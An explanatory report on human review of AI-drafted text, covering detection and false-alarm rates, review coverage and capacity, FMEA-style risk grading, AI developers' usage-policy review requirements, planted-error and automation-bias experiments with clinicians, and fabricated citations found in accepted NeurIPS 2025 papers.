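# Human review of AI output: choosing what to check, how much to check, and what reviewers catch

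## What human review of AI output does, and which content calls for it

Human review of AI output means having a person read what an AI system has written and, where it is wrong, correct it or stop it from being used before anyone relies on it. Hospitals use it for AI-drafted messages to patients, law firms for court filings, and insurers for letters that tell members what their plan will cover. These texts are written by language models, which produce fluent prose whether or not it is accurate. Some of what they write is fabricated content, which is a statement, figure, quotation or source that the system invented and presented as real.

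AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes clinicians as moving from decision-maker to reviewer, acting as the "final filter" on what the AI drafts. The agency adds that this works only if people review effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the limits of review capacity, that rules calling for human oversight presuppose that reviewers can scrutinise everything they approve, however much there is.

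### Four outcomes

A reviewer either marks a draft as faulty or passes it, and the draft is either faulty or sound. This gives four possible outcomes, as with a smoke alarm or a screening test. Marking a faulty draft is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Marking a sound draft is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct pass.

Two rates describe how good the reviewer is. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer recognises as faulty, among those reviewed. The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly marks. (Neither is any use without the other. A reviewer who marks every single draft has a perfect detection rate.)

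An invented health insurer sends 10,000 AI-drafted letters a month, and 2% of the drafts are faulty. Reviewers read every letter, with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. A careful check takes five minutes, which costs $5 a letter at $60 an hour. All of these numbers are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Reviewer marks it faulty | Reviewer passes it | Total |
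|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty letters | 140 (hits) | 60 (misses) | 200 |
| Sound letters | 490 (false alarms) | 9,310 (correct passes) | 9,800 |
| Total | 630 | 9,370 | 10,000 |

Reading the letters takes 833 hours and costs $50,000 a month. It cuts the number of faulty letters sent out from 200 to 60.

Of the 630 letters that reviewers mark (left-hand column), only 140, or 22%, are faulty, even though reviewers wrongly mark just one sound letter in twenty. Sound letters outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even this low error rate produces more false marks than correct ones. With a better model, an even smaller share of the marked letters would be faulty. If only 0.2% of drafts were faulty, the same reviewers would mark 513 letters and be right about 14 of them, under 3%. Somebody then has to recheck each marked letter, and may "correct" one that was already right.

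### How many errors escape

An escaped error is a faulty output that goes out because nobody checked it, or because the reviewer missed the fault. Write N for the number of outputs and p for the error rate, the share of outputs that are faulty before any review. Then N × p outputs are faulty. Write c for review coverage, the share of outputs that a person checks. If the insurer picks letters to check at random, a faulty letter has the same chance c of reaching a reviewer as any other letter, and once there it has a chance d, the detection rate, of being recognised. The chance that both happen is c × d, and everything else escapes:

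Escaped errors = N × p × (1 − c × d)

At full coverage the insurer is left with 10,000 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 faulty letters, as in the table. At half coverage it is left with 130, of which 100 were never read and 30 were read and passed. The formula is correct only if reviewers fix every fault they find and introduce no new ones.

Naito uses a more compact version, Vp(1 − d), where V is the volume of outputs and d is the chance that an error gets caught at all, so his d corresponds to c × d here. He points out that an institution observes, and learns from, only Vpd errors. Suppose the insurer's log shows 140 caught faults in a month of full coverage. There could have been 200 faulty letters and a detection rate of 0.7, or 700 faulty letters and a detection rate of 0.2, in which case 560 bad letters went out. To distinguish these cases, someone has to measure d separately, most directly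 with planted errors, which are known faults that the insurer inserts on purpose.

Multiplying c by d is valid only if letters are chosen independently of whether they are faulty and the detection rate doesn't change with the number of letters to read. In a working review operation, neither condition is likely to hold for long.

Targeting deliberately breaks the first condition. Suppose the insurer reads the half of its letters that look riskiest, and that this half contains 80% of the faulty ones. Reviewers then catch 200 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 112 faults, leaving 88 uncaught. Picking half the letters at random would leave 130 uncaught for the same money. The relevant coverage is that of the *faulty* letters, which is 0.8 here. The overall coverage of 0.5 understates it, and would overstate it if the targeting rule were bad. Targeting can also change the detection rate. Letters that look risky may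 contain glaring mistakes or mistakes that only a specialist would spot, so a rate measured on random letters may not apply to them.

The second condition fails when reviewers have too much work. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. The insurer needs 833 hours. If it has 400, it can read about 4,800 letters properly or all 10,000 at 2.4 minutes each. Reading all of them gives nominal coverage of 100%, but the detection rate falls by an amount nobody has recorded. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis but has one good piece of evidence from a related field. When patent examiners are promoted and have fewer hours for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. AHRQ lists two other reasons d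 can fall. People who are short of time show more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. They also monitor a system less closely when it is highly reliable, so d may fall as p falls.

### Stopping a letter and learning from it

All of this concerns review before release, when the reviewer can still stop the letter. In an audit after release, auditors use a known random procedure to select letters that have already gone out, check them, and estimate the error rate from the results. A member who received a wrong letter gets at best a correction, but later members may benefit much more if the audit exposes a recurring fault.

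A monthly quality sample does not safeguard every letter, though organisations sometimes describe it that way. Suppose the insurer samples 200 of its 10,000 letters, a coverage of 0.02. Reviewers would stop about three of the 200 faulty letters if they read the sample before release, and none if they read it afterwards. The sample may still be well worth its $1,000 as a measurement.

### Content that contradicts a source, and content that has none

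The reviewer's task also depends on the kind of fabrication. Some fabrications contradict a source, as when a draft gives a member's deductible as $1,500 but the plan document lists $2,500. A reviewer with the document open can spot the mismatch in seconds, and ordinary software could too, since both numbers are in known places.

Now suppose the draft refers to a phone call on 3 March in which the member agreed to a change of plan, and there was no such call. Nothing in the file conflicts with this. The reviewer would have to search the call records, find nothing, and then decide whether the records are complete. Summarisation researchers call a claim that contradicts the source an intrinsic hallucination, and one that the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic hallucination. A reviewer who only looks for conflicts between the letter and the file will miss the phone call. To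 catch it, the reviewer has to look for a record that supports each claim in the letter and strike any claim that has none. This is slower and takes up much of the five minutes.

Naito describes a step before either check, which he calls triage, in which the reviewer works out what kind of statement a passage is and so what standard applies to it. Someone reading a thermometer already knows the reading is a temperature, but an AI-drafted refusal may put a fact ("your plan excludes cosmetic surgery") and an inference ("this operation is cosmetic in your case") in the same sentence. The plan document is enough to check the fact but not the inference.

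### Grading the consequence

Reviewers can't check every sentence of every letter against its source, so they have to choose which letters to check that closely. One basis for choosing is consequence, meaning the expected loss if a faulty output goes out and someone acts on it. This depends on how severe the harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it reaches, and whether someone later in the process would notice the fault in time.

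The harm an error does depends not only on how serious it looks but also on whether it can be undone and whether someone is likely to catch it. A wrong premium is annoying, but the insurer can refund it. A wrong deadline for appealing a refusal looks like a smaller mistake, but once the true deadline has passed, the member may have lost the appeal for good. A tenfold error in a drug dose is far more dangerous than either, but a pharmacist has a fair chance of catching it before it harms the patient, whereas no one checks the deadline before the member relies on it. The people who rely on a text may also be far removed from it. Naito counts academic peer review among his high-loss fields for this reason. In 2020, the World Health Organization suspended its testing of hydroxychloroquine in a large trial because of a paper, since retracted, whose data nobody could verify.

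He also restricts his argument to outputs whose correctness no mechanical or formal check can establish, which is a useful restriction for the insurer. Software can check names, amounts and dates against a database, so reviewers' time is better spent checking whether the stated reason for a refusal follows from the plan's wording.

Engineers have a standard procedure for this sort of grading, called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which healthcare adopted from the aerospace and car industries in the early 1990s. A team maps a process, lists the ways each step can fail, and rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detectability. Failures that are harder to detect get higher detectability ratings. On the scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, 1 means that someone is almost certain to detect the failure and 10 means that detection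 is almost impossible. The team multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the failures that score highest. When deciding what needs review, the team should rate detectability as it would be without the reviewer, because counting the reviewer would lower the score and make the review seem unnecessary.

The three ratings are good questions to ask, but multiplying them is the weak part. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) point out in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that the ratings are ordinal. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the products have no clear meaning. If the insurer's wrong appeal deadline is rated 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 8 for detectability, and misprinted call-centre hours are rated 3, 8 and 8, both products are 192. Raising each severity by one point brings the deadline to 216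 and the call-centre hours to 256, so the trivial fault now ranks above the serious one. The possible products are also unevenly spaced. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the next value below 1,000 is 900.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the method's results with three years of incident reports. Two hospital teams in England had used the method on the prescribing and monitoring of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. The teams' probability scores bore little relation to how often staff reported the same failures. The comparison can't show that the scores were wrong, because 22 incidents is a small number and an incident database only includes what somebody noticed and reported. But those limits don't easily explain why neither team listed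 omitted doses. A team grading AI letters from its own experience will probably have similar gaps, and it won't rate errors it has never thought of.

The usual fix is to estimate a probability and a loss in dollars, which can validly be multiplied, and compare their product with the cost of a check. Two extreme cases show how the methods differ.

Suppose a million letters all give the wrong opening hours for a call centre, and one of them also tells a member to take ten times the prescribed dose. If the opening hours error is rated 2 for severity, 10 for occurrence and 8 for detection, it scores 160 (2 × 10 × 8). The overdose, rated 10, 1 and 8, scores 80, so FMEA ranks it below the opening hours.

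The losses can also be compared in dollars, again using assumed figures. If each wrong opening time wastes one minute of somebody's day, at $20 an hour, the million letters cost about $333,000. If the overdose letter has a one in ten chance of killing its reader, and the insurer values a death at $10 million, the expected loss is $1 million, which reverses the earlier order. If each recipient lost four minutes, the million letters would again have the larger loss. Some people will find that absurd because they deny that any number of wasted minutes adds up to a death. An insurer that agrees with them can instead send every letter with a possibly lethal error to a reviewer, regardless of the expected loss.

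But the ranking matters less than what a reviewer could do about each error. The wrong opening hours are the same in every letter, so one person can find them by reading one letter and remove them all by editing the template. There is no need to check a million letters for them. Checking a million letters for the overdose, at $5 each, would cost $5 million and avert an expected $700,000 of harm at a detection rate of 0.7. If only 2,000 of those letters mention a dose, checking just those costs $10,000 and averts the same expected harm. It therefore makes sense to grade letters by what they contain, because the insurer can see that in advance but can't see which letter is the lethal one.

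The volume of output is worth monitoring even when errors are rare. Naito argues that in high-loss fields, people's tolerance depends on the absolute number of serious failures. If an insurer cuts its error rate from 2% to 1% but sends 40,000 letters instead of 10,000, the number of faulty letters doubles from 200 to 400.

### What laws and AI developers require

The best-known legal duty is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must provide these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them detect anomalies and helps them stay aware of automation bias. This duty does not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU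 AI Act Update* (2026). For AI inside regulated products, the European Commission gives the date as 2 August 2028. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay largely to late technical standards.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the Act's clause on automation bias weak because the Act focuses on the provider, although the system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause the bias. The analysis also describes awareness as hard to enforce in law. A reviewer who is aware of the bias can still have only 2.4 minutes to review each letter.

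For many organisations, the rules already in force are contractual and appear in the usage policies of the companies whose models they use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tightened its wording in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), effective 12 November. Its *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person with the authority to change a high-risk recommendation to "meaningfully review" it before it reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to implement a decision. High-risk areas include the outcome of insurance claims and decisions on coverage, prior authorisation and medical necessity. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved.

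Anthropic does not require review before a customer pays a claim or approves care that a clinician has ordered, provided the decision is wholly favourable and the law allows it. A partial approval still needs review. Assuming that 3,000 of the insurer's 10,000 letters convey a refusal, reduction or condition that the model recommended, mandatory review takes 250 hours and costs $15,000 a month, less than a third of the cost of reading every letter.

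This is a sensible rough grading by consequence, but it can miss harmful errors. A mistaken approval harms the member badly if the insurer revokes it after the operation. Anthropic also exempts internal drafting and carrying out decisions that a person has already made. The rule may therefore not cover a refusal that a human decided on and Claude wrote up, even though the text can still contain an invented appeal deadline.

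Other developers' policies on this are shorter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, forbid automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas "without human review", including insurance, legal and medical uses. They have no general exemption for favourable decisions. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" in high-risk domains, including insurance, and calls for human supervision, a looser term than review.

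In the formula's terms, Anthropic and OpenAI set c to 1 for a class of outputs, but none of the three developers sets a figure for d or a minimum time per item. Anthropic comes closest by requiring a reviewer with the training or experience to evaluate the output. An insurer could hire such reviewers and give them 400 hours to check 10,000 letters, which is too few, without falling short of any figure in these policies.

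## Experiments that plant errors to see whether reviewers notice

Neither these policies nor the insurer's log gives a detection rate, so the best evidence comes from experiments with planted errors. Researchers mix faulty drafts with sound ones, give the set to reviewers, and count how many faults the reviewers miss.

### Recognising AI text and recognising false text

In many studies of whether people can "detect AI", participants judge whether a machine wrote a text, not whether the text is true. These judgments differ because a language model can write an accurate letter and a person can invent a source.

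Öztürk and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invent a dataset of nearly 1,000 patients, analyse it and write an entire medical paper about survival after cardiac arrest outside hospital. Fourteen experienced journal reviewers then assessed the manuscript, after a warning that AI might have written it. Sharma (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, reports that 11 of the 14 didn't recognise it as AI-generated. Six of the 14 recommended rejection. Since only three had recognised the paper as AI-generated, at least three of those six recommended rejection without recognising this.

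These numbers don't include how many reviewers realised that the patients didn't exist, which is the figure a journal most needs. A reviewer can reject a paper for its thin discussion and still believe all its data. The reviewers who recognised the use of AI mentioned template-like phrasing, repetitive language and odd statistical formatting. A paper about real patients could easily have the same features if a researcher used GPT-4o to write it.

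How well people recognise AI authorship also varies widely with the text. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to questions about drug treatment, evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 judgements, probably helped by the fact that those answers were more than twice as long as the physicians'. Recognising the chatbot's answers did not show whether they were accurate, and two other investigators had to screen the answers for errors separately. Patient messages were harder to identify in an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. The 49 healthcare professionals in that experiment correctly identified 73% of GPT's messages but only 50% of the doctors' messages.

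Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had people rate news fragments on two separate scales, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate. They conclude that people can't tell machine text from human text, but the evidence is weak because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, leaving little human text for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made over 5,000 judgements, but the paper reports 2,318. The study wasn't designed to test whether people catch hallucinations. The researchers checked the AI-written fragments for factual consistency so that people would judge their style.

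The insurer can ignore authorship altogether. AI drafted every letter, and the reviewers know it.

### Physicians answering patients

The experiment closest to the insurer's situation comes from primary care. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians edited the replies and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages*, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 fixed all four.

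At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, for a total of at least 52 misses out of a possible 80. The average implies about 53, so the four drafts must have been about equally hard, and one unusually well-hidden mistake can't explain the result.

The insurer's assumed detection rate was 70%, so reviewers who read all 10,000 letters would miss 60 of the 200 faulty ones. If they caught only a third, as these physicians did, they would miss 133.

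Of the 20 physicians, 18 agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use. But 19 had let at least one faulty draft through, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

The main outcome covers only the faulty drafts, so it corresponds to the detection rate and leaves out the false alarm rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that a test must measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

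Records from real use are somewhat more encouraging. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) covers 1,570 messages for which clinicians could use an AI draft or discard it. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 they used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded. Clinicians may have been avoiding bad drafts, but it might also be that easy messages lead to drafts with fewer errors that are more usable. A few subtle faults were more common in the drafts clinicians used. For example, failure to escalate the patient's care was 1.1 percentage points more frequent, but that difference amounts to only one or two of the 132 drafts.

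### Noticing a fault and correcting it

Biro and colleagues counted edits, but a physician may leave an error unedited for several reasons. The physician may have missed it, or may have seen it and thought it too small to fix. Better highlighting might help reviewers notice errors they would otherwise miss, but it would do little when a reviewer sees an error and chooses to leave it.

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, looked for this difference in the brain by recording EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp, from 27 people aged 19 to 30, most of them students. Each participant looked at a photograph for six seconds, read an AI-written sentence about it one word at a time, and pressed a key to say whether the sentence matched. Half of the 120 sentences contained a hallucination, such as an object that wasn't in the picture.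 Participants judged 84.3% of the sentences correctly.

When participants caught a hallucination, the false word evoked a stronger brain response than words in accurate sentences. The difference began around a tenth of a second after the word appeared, in a signal associated with attention, and continued past half a second, in a signal associated with reanalysing a sentence that doesn't fit. When participants missed a hallucination, their response didn't differ significantly from their response to accurate text in any time window or brain region. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers trained to identify hallucinated sentences from the EEG alone scored up to 0.98 for hallucinations that the reader had caught and between 0.49 and 0.57 for those that the reader had missed.

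So participants seem not to have noticed most of the hallucinations they missed, rather than noticing them and letting them pass. But the detection rates for each type of hallucination imply that each participant missed only about seven of the 60, which is very little data to average. The researchers calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large differences. Unlike a physician with a full inbox, these participants also had no reason to keep quiet about a mismatch.

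Some reviewers look for faults in the wrong place. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose code contained silent defects, which don't make the program fail. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their detection rate varied substantially. An insurer that counts reviewers' clicks or asks how sure they are could therefore get reassuring numbers from people who are missing the faults.

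Some reviewers don't check at all. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and checking stayed rare. Some students said they already trusted AI's mathematics, and some blamed the time limits, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines.

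A reviewer who rejects a wrong output may still be unable to correct it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a test on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the correct answer only 28.9% of the time. This matters less for the insurer if reviewers can pass a doubtful letter to a specialist instead of fixing it themselves.

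### Automation bias as a measured effect

The same test shows that good suggestions can be hard to tell from bad ones. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. If rejecting a suggestion counts as flagging an error, they had a detection rate of 39% and a false alarm rate of 23%.

To measure automation bias, researchers have to change the AI's advice and see whether people's judgements change with it. Adopting a wrong suggestion isn't enough to show the bias, because the person might have made the same mistake without the advice.

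In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

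| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would conclude that an inexperienced reader with AI is as good as a very experienced one. Experience made a large difference when the suggestions were wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those ratings wrong.

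The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of each gap is the benefit of good advice rather than the harm from bad advice. The same is true of a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025 and published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unmodified, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next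 steps.

The physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% of cases with flawed ones.

The harm from reading a wrong recommendation was probably greater than 14 points, because that average includes cases where participants saw no wrong recommendation. Half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

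People sometimes cite the trial as proof that training doesn't work. It can't show that, as Sánchez points out, because every participant had taken the course and there was no untrained group to compare them with. Perhaps untrained physicians would have done even worse. (In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the AI's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points.)

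To find out how many errors the AI caused, a study needs cases in which physicians didn't see its advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced diagnoses for every consultation, but the physicians saw them only in a randomly chosen 140. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where they saw its diagnoses and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where they didn't.

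If the hidden cases are a fair guide, about 21 of the 29 matching errors would have happened without the AI, so most of the 56.9% wouldn't reflect blind obedience. The adjusted rate of matching errors was 17 points higher than in the hidden cases, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (the interval ran from 2.7 points lower to 36.8 points higher). The physicians also did better overall with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among up to three in 74.6% of consultations, against 62.3% without it, after adjustment. However, the researchers had chosen difficult cases, on which physicians have more to gain from help, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

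What the AI leaves unmarked can also mislead reviewers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Because the same readers worked both ways, the drop is better evidence of harm than a comparison with correct advice, though ten readers is a very small group. If an insurer's software highlights doubtful sentences, its reviewers may similarly miss more of the errors in sentences that aren't highlighted.

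These effects may not be specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way, so reviewers might be misled just as easily by a letter that a colleague had drafted.

### Reviewers who did well

Reviewers sometimes catch most of the planted errors. Gertz and colleagues seeded 200 radiology reports with omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. According to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes from speech, cites a result in which human review cut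 clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The task probably explains part of the difference. The radiologists were looking for errors, while Biro's physicians were answering patients and had to catch errors along the way. The errors also differed in how easy they were to spot from the text alone. A reviewer can see a spelling mistake, or a fracture that is in the left wrist in one line and the right wrist in another, but a reply to a patient that leaves out an urgent warning can read perfectly well. These explanations are guesses from comparing separate studies. A proper test would give the same drafts to two groups of reviewers and tell only one group to look for errors.

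The students in the EEG experiment, who only had to look for hallucinations, also did well, catching about 88% of them. Since their accuracy over all 120 sentences was only 84.3%, they must have wrongly rejected about a fifth of the sound sentences. A high detection rate may therefore partly reflect a tendency to reject sound work as well as faulty work. If the insurer's reviewers worked at the students' rates, with the assumed 2% of letters faulty, they would stop 176 of the 200 faulty letters and 1,960 sound ones.

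Omissions seem to be hard for all reviewers to catch. *For the record* attributes this to the reviewer having to recognise what is absent rather than correct what is present. AI reviewers have the same trouble. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. Similarly, a reviewer who checked each sentence of the insurer's letter against the file would miss an appeal deadline that the draft had left out. With a list of what each type of letter must contain, the reviewer would at least know what to look for.

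### Lawyers, editors, fact-checkers and auditors

Most of this evidence comes from medicine. Few comparable experiments have tested lawyers, professional editors, fact-checkers or auditors, and the closest studies mostly measure something else.

The materials for an experiment with lawyers already exist. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a set of 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with injected citation errors, modelled on errors in real filings, and used it to test five AI models. Giving a sample of the excerpts to practising lawyers, with a realistic deadline, would fill much of the gap in the evidence about lawyers. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes a survey of 380 law students in India, in which those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. These self-reports can't show whether the students would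 catch the next fabrication, and the paper calls for research with practising advocates.

The closest thing to a study of editors is *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), in which novices revised AI-drafted audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what is on screen. They tended to stay close to the draft's wording, and most of them kept some of the subtle errors. One draft said a circle was around the centre of a neuron when it was around the centre of a smaller part, the dendritic section. Another mentioned chili sauce, which the AI had taken from the video's YouTube description. The editing screen didn't show that description, so the editors couldn't see where the detail came from. The insurer could create the same problem by letting its model use call records that its reviewers can't open.

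*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) comes closer to properly measuring review in writing tasks. Participants judged AI-generated plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained synthetic errors, and the researchers counted both missed errors and needless objections. Participants were generally less accurate on the tasks with errors than on those without, as one would expect if people accept drafts by default.

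Research on auditors has looked at the opposite mistake, distrusting sound work. Gies Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice based on AI-generated content. The advice was always the same, and only the specialist's reliance on AI in preparing it varied (Illinois CPA Society, 2026). Discounting it would count as a false alarm in a review operation. The experiments can't show how many faults the auditors would have caught, because the advice contained none.

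### How far the results carry over to real work

The experiments contain far more errors than reviewers usually meet.

| Setting | Source | Share of items that were faulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted replies to patients | PcMED Project | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Mammograms with suggested ratings, after the first ten | Sánchez | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Recommendations for written cases, flawed group | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 3 of 6 (50%) |
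| AI-written sentences about photographs | Zhu and colleagues | 60 of 120 (50%) |

For comparison, Taylor et al. (2026) found significant errors in 19 of 356 AI-written clinical notes, or 5.3%. Physicians left 14.9% of the notes in that study unedited, which isn't alarming in itself, since most notes had no significant errors.

Error rates per sentence look lower still. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-generated notes, in which 1.47% of sentences contained hallucinations and the omission rate was 3.45%. If hallucinations occurred independently across sentences, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would still contain at least one. An insurer comparing its own error rate with published ones has to check whether the published rates are per sentence or per document.

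Experimenters plant many errors because reviewers would otherwise have to read too many drafts. At the insurer's assumed rate of 2%, for example, a physician would have to read 200 drafts to encounter four faulty ones. But someone who finds a mistake in the first few drafts has good reason to read the rest more suspiciously, and reviewers may well catch fewer faults when faults are rare. If so, detection rates from these experiments would overstate the share of faults that reviewers catch in ordinary work.

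Suspicion can also raise the share of errors that reviewers catch. People who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than usual, and the reviewers of the GPT-4o manuscript had an explicit warning. Other features of the experiments can lower that share. No patient would suffer from a careless answer, and Dratsch and colleagues won the radiologists' trust with ten correct suggestions before introducing any wrong ones. Nobody knows how large these effects are, so there is no sensible way to correct the published figures for them.

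The main medical experiments each had only 10 to 44 participants, most of whom saw only a handful of errors. Biro and colleagues' 20 physicians had 80 chances to catch an error, but these involved only four different errors. Another 200 physicians would give a very precise estimate for those four drafts, but a fifth draft with a different kind of mistake could still have a quite different detection rate. For an insurer whose letters can contain wrong deductibles, invented phone calls and missing deadlines, the variety of errors in a test matters at least as much as the number of reviewers.

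## Fabricated content that passed human review in courts and journals

Researchers who plant errors know how many there are to find, but when a fabrication is discovered in a published paper or a court filing, we can be certain only that it got past the people who read it. Still, these failures happened in real work, under deadlines, and researchers have now counted thousands of them.

### Invented citations at an AI conference

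NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each of which three to five expert reviewers had read. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, then ran its citation checker on 4,841 of the papers and had staff investigate what it flagged. The company reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of those it scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 citations by their most obvious defect.

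| Type of citation | Number | Quick check that it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | The title suits the subject and the journal sounds right |
| Partly corrupted, with real and false details mixed | 27 | The reader recognises the authors or the paper |
| Real identifier attached to the wrong work | 4 | The link opens a genuine paper |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | None |
| Invented title that fits a real researcher's field | 1 | The title is what that person might have written |

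One of the wholly invented citations credits "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars and gives a volume and page range in a real engineering journal. Searching for the title would expose most citations like this, but a reviewer who only skims the list sees nothing odd. A search can also mislead a hasty reader. One nonexistent paper also appeared in the reference list of an early version of someone else's paper, which the reader could take as proof that it exists.

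The partly corrupted citations look familiar because they contain real details. One lists nine power-systems researchers who did publish together in 2020, but gives the wrong title and volume. Another names a real paper on testing AI reasoning, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone else and gives the wrong conference. A reader could still find that paper, so the harm is much smaller than with an invented source.

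A citation with the wrong identifier can mislead even a reviewer who clicks the link, because the link opens a real paper. The reviewer has to notice that the paper's title and authors differ from those in the citation. Ansari found this as a secondary defect in another 29 citations. The only reliable check is to confirm that the authors, title, venue, date and identifier all belong to the same work.

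Ansari emphasizes that all 100 citations combined more than one kind of deception. But Ansari, the only coder, gave every citation both a primary and a secondary category, so the procedure guaranteed this result.

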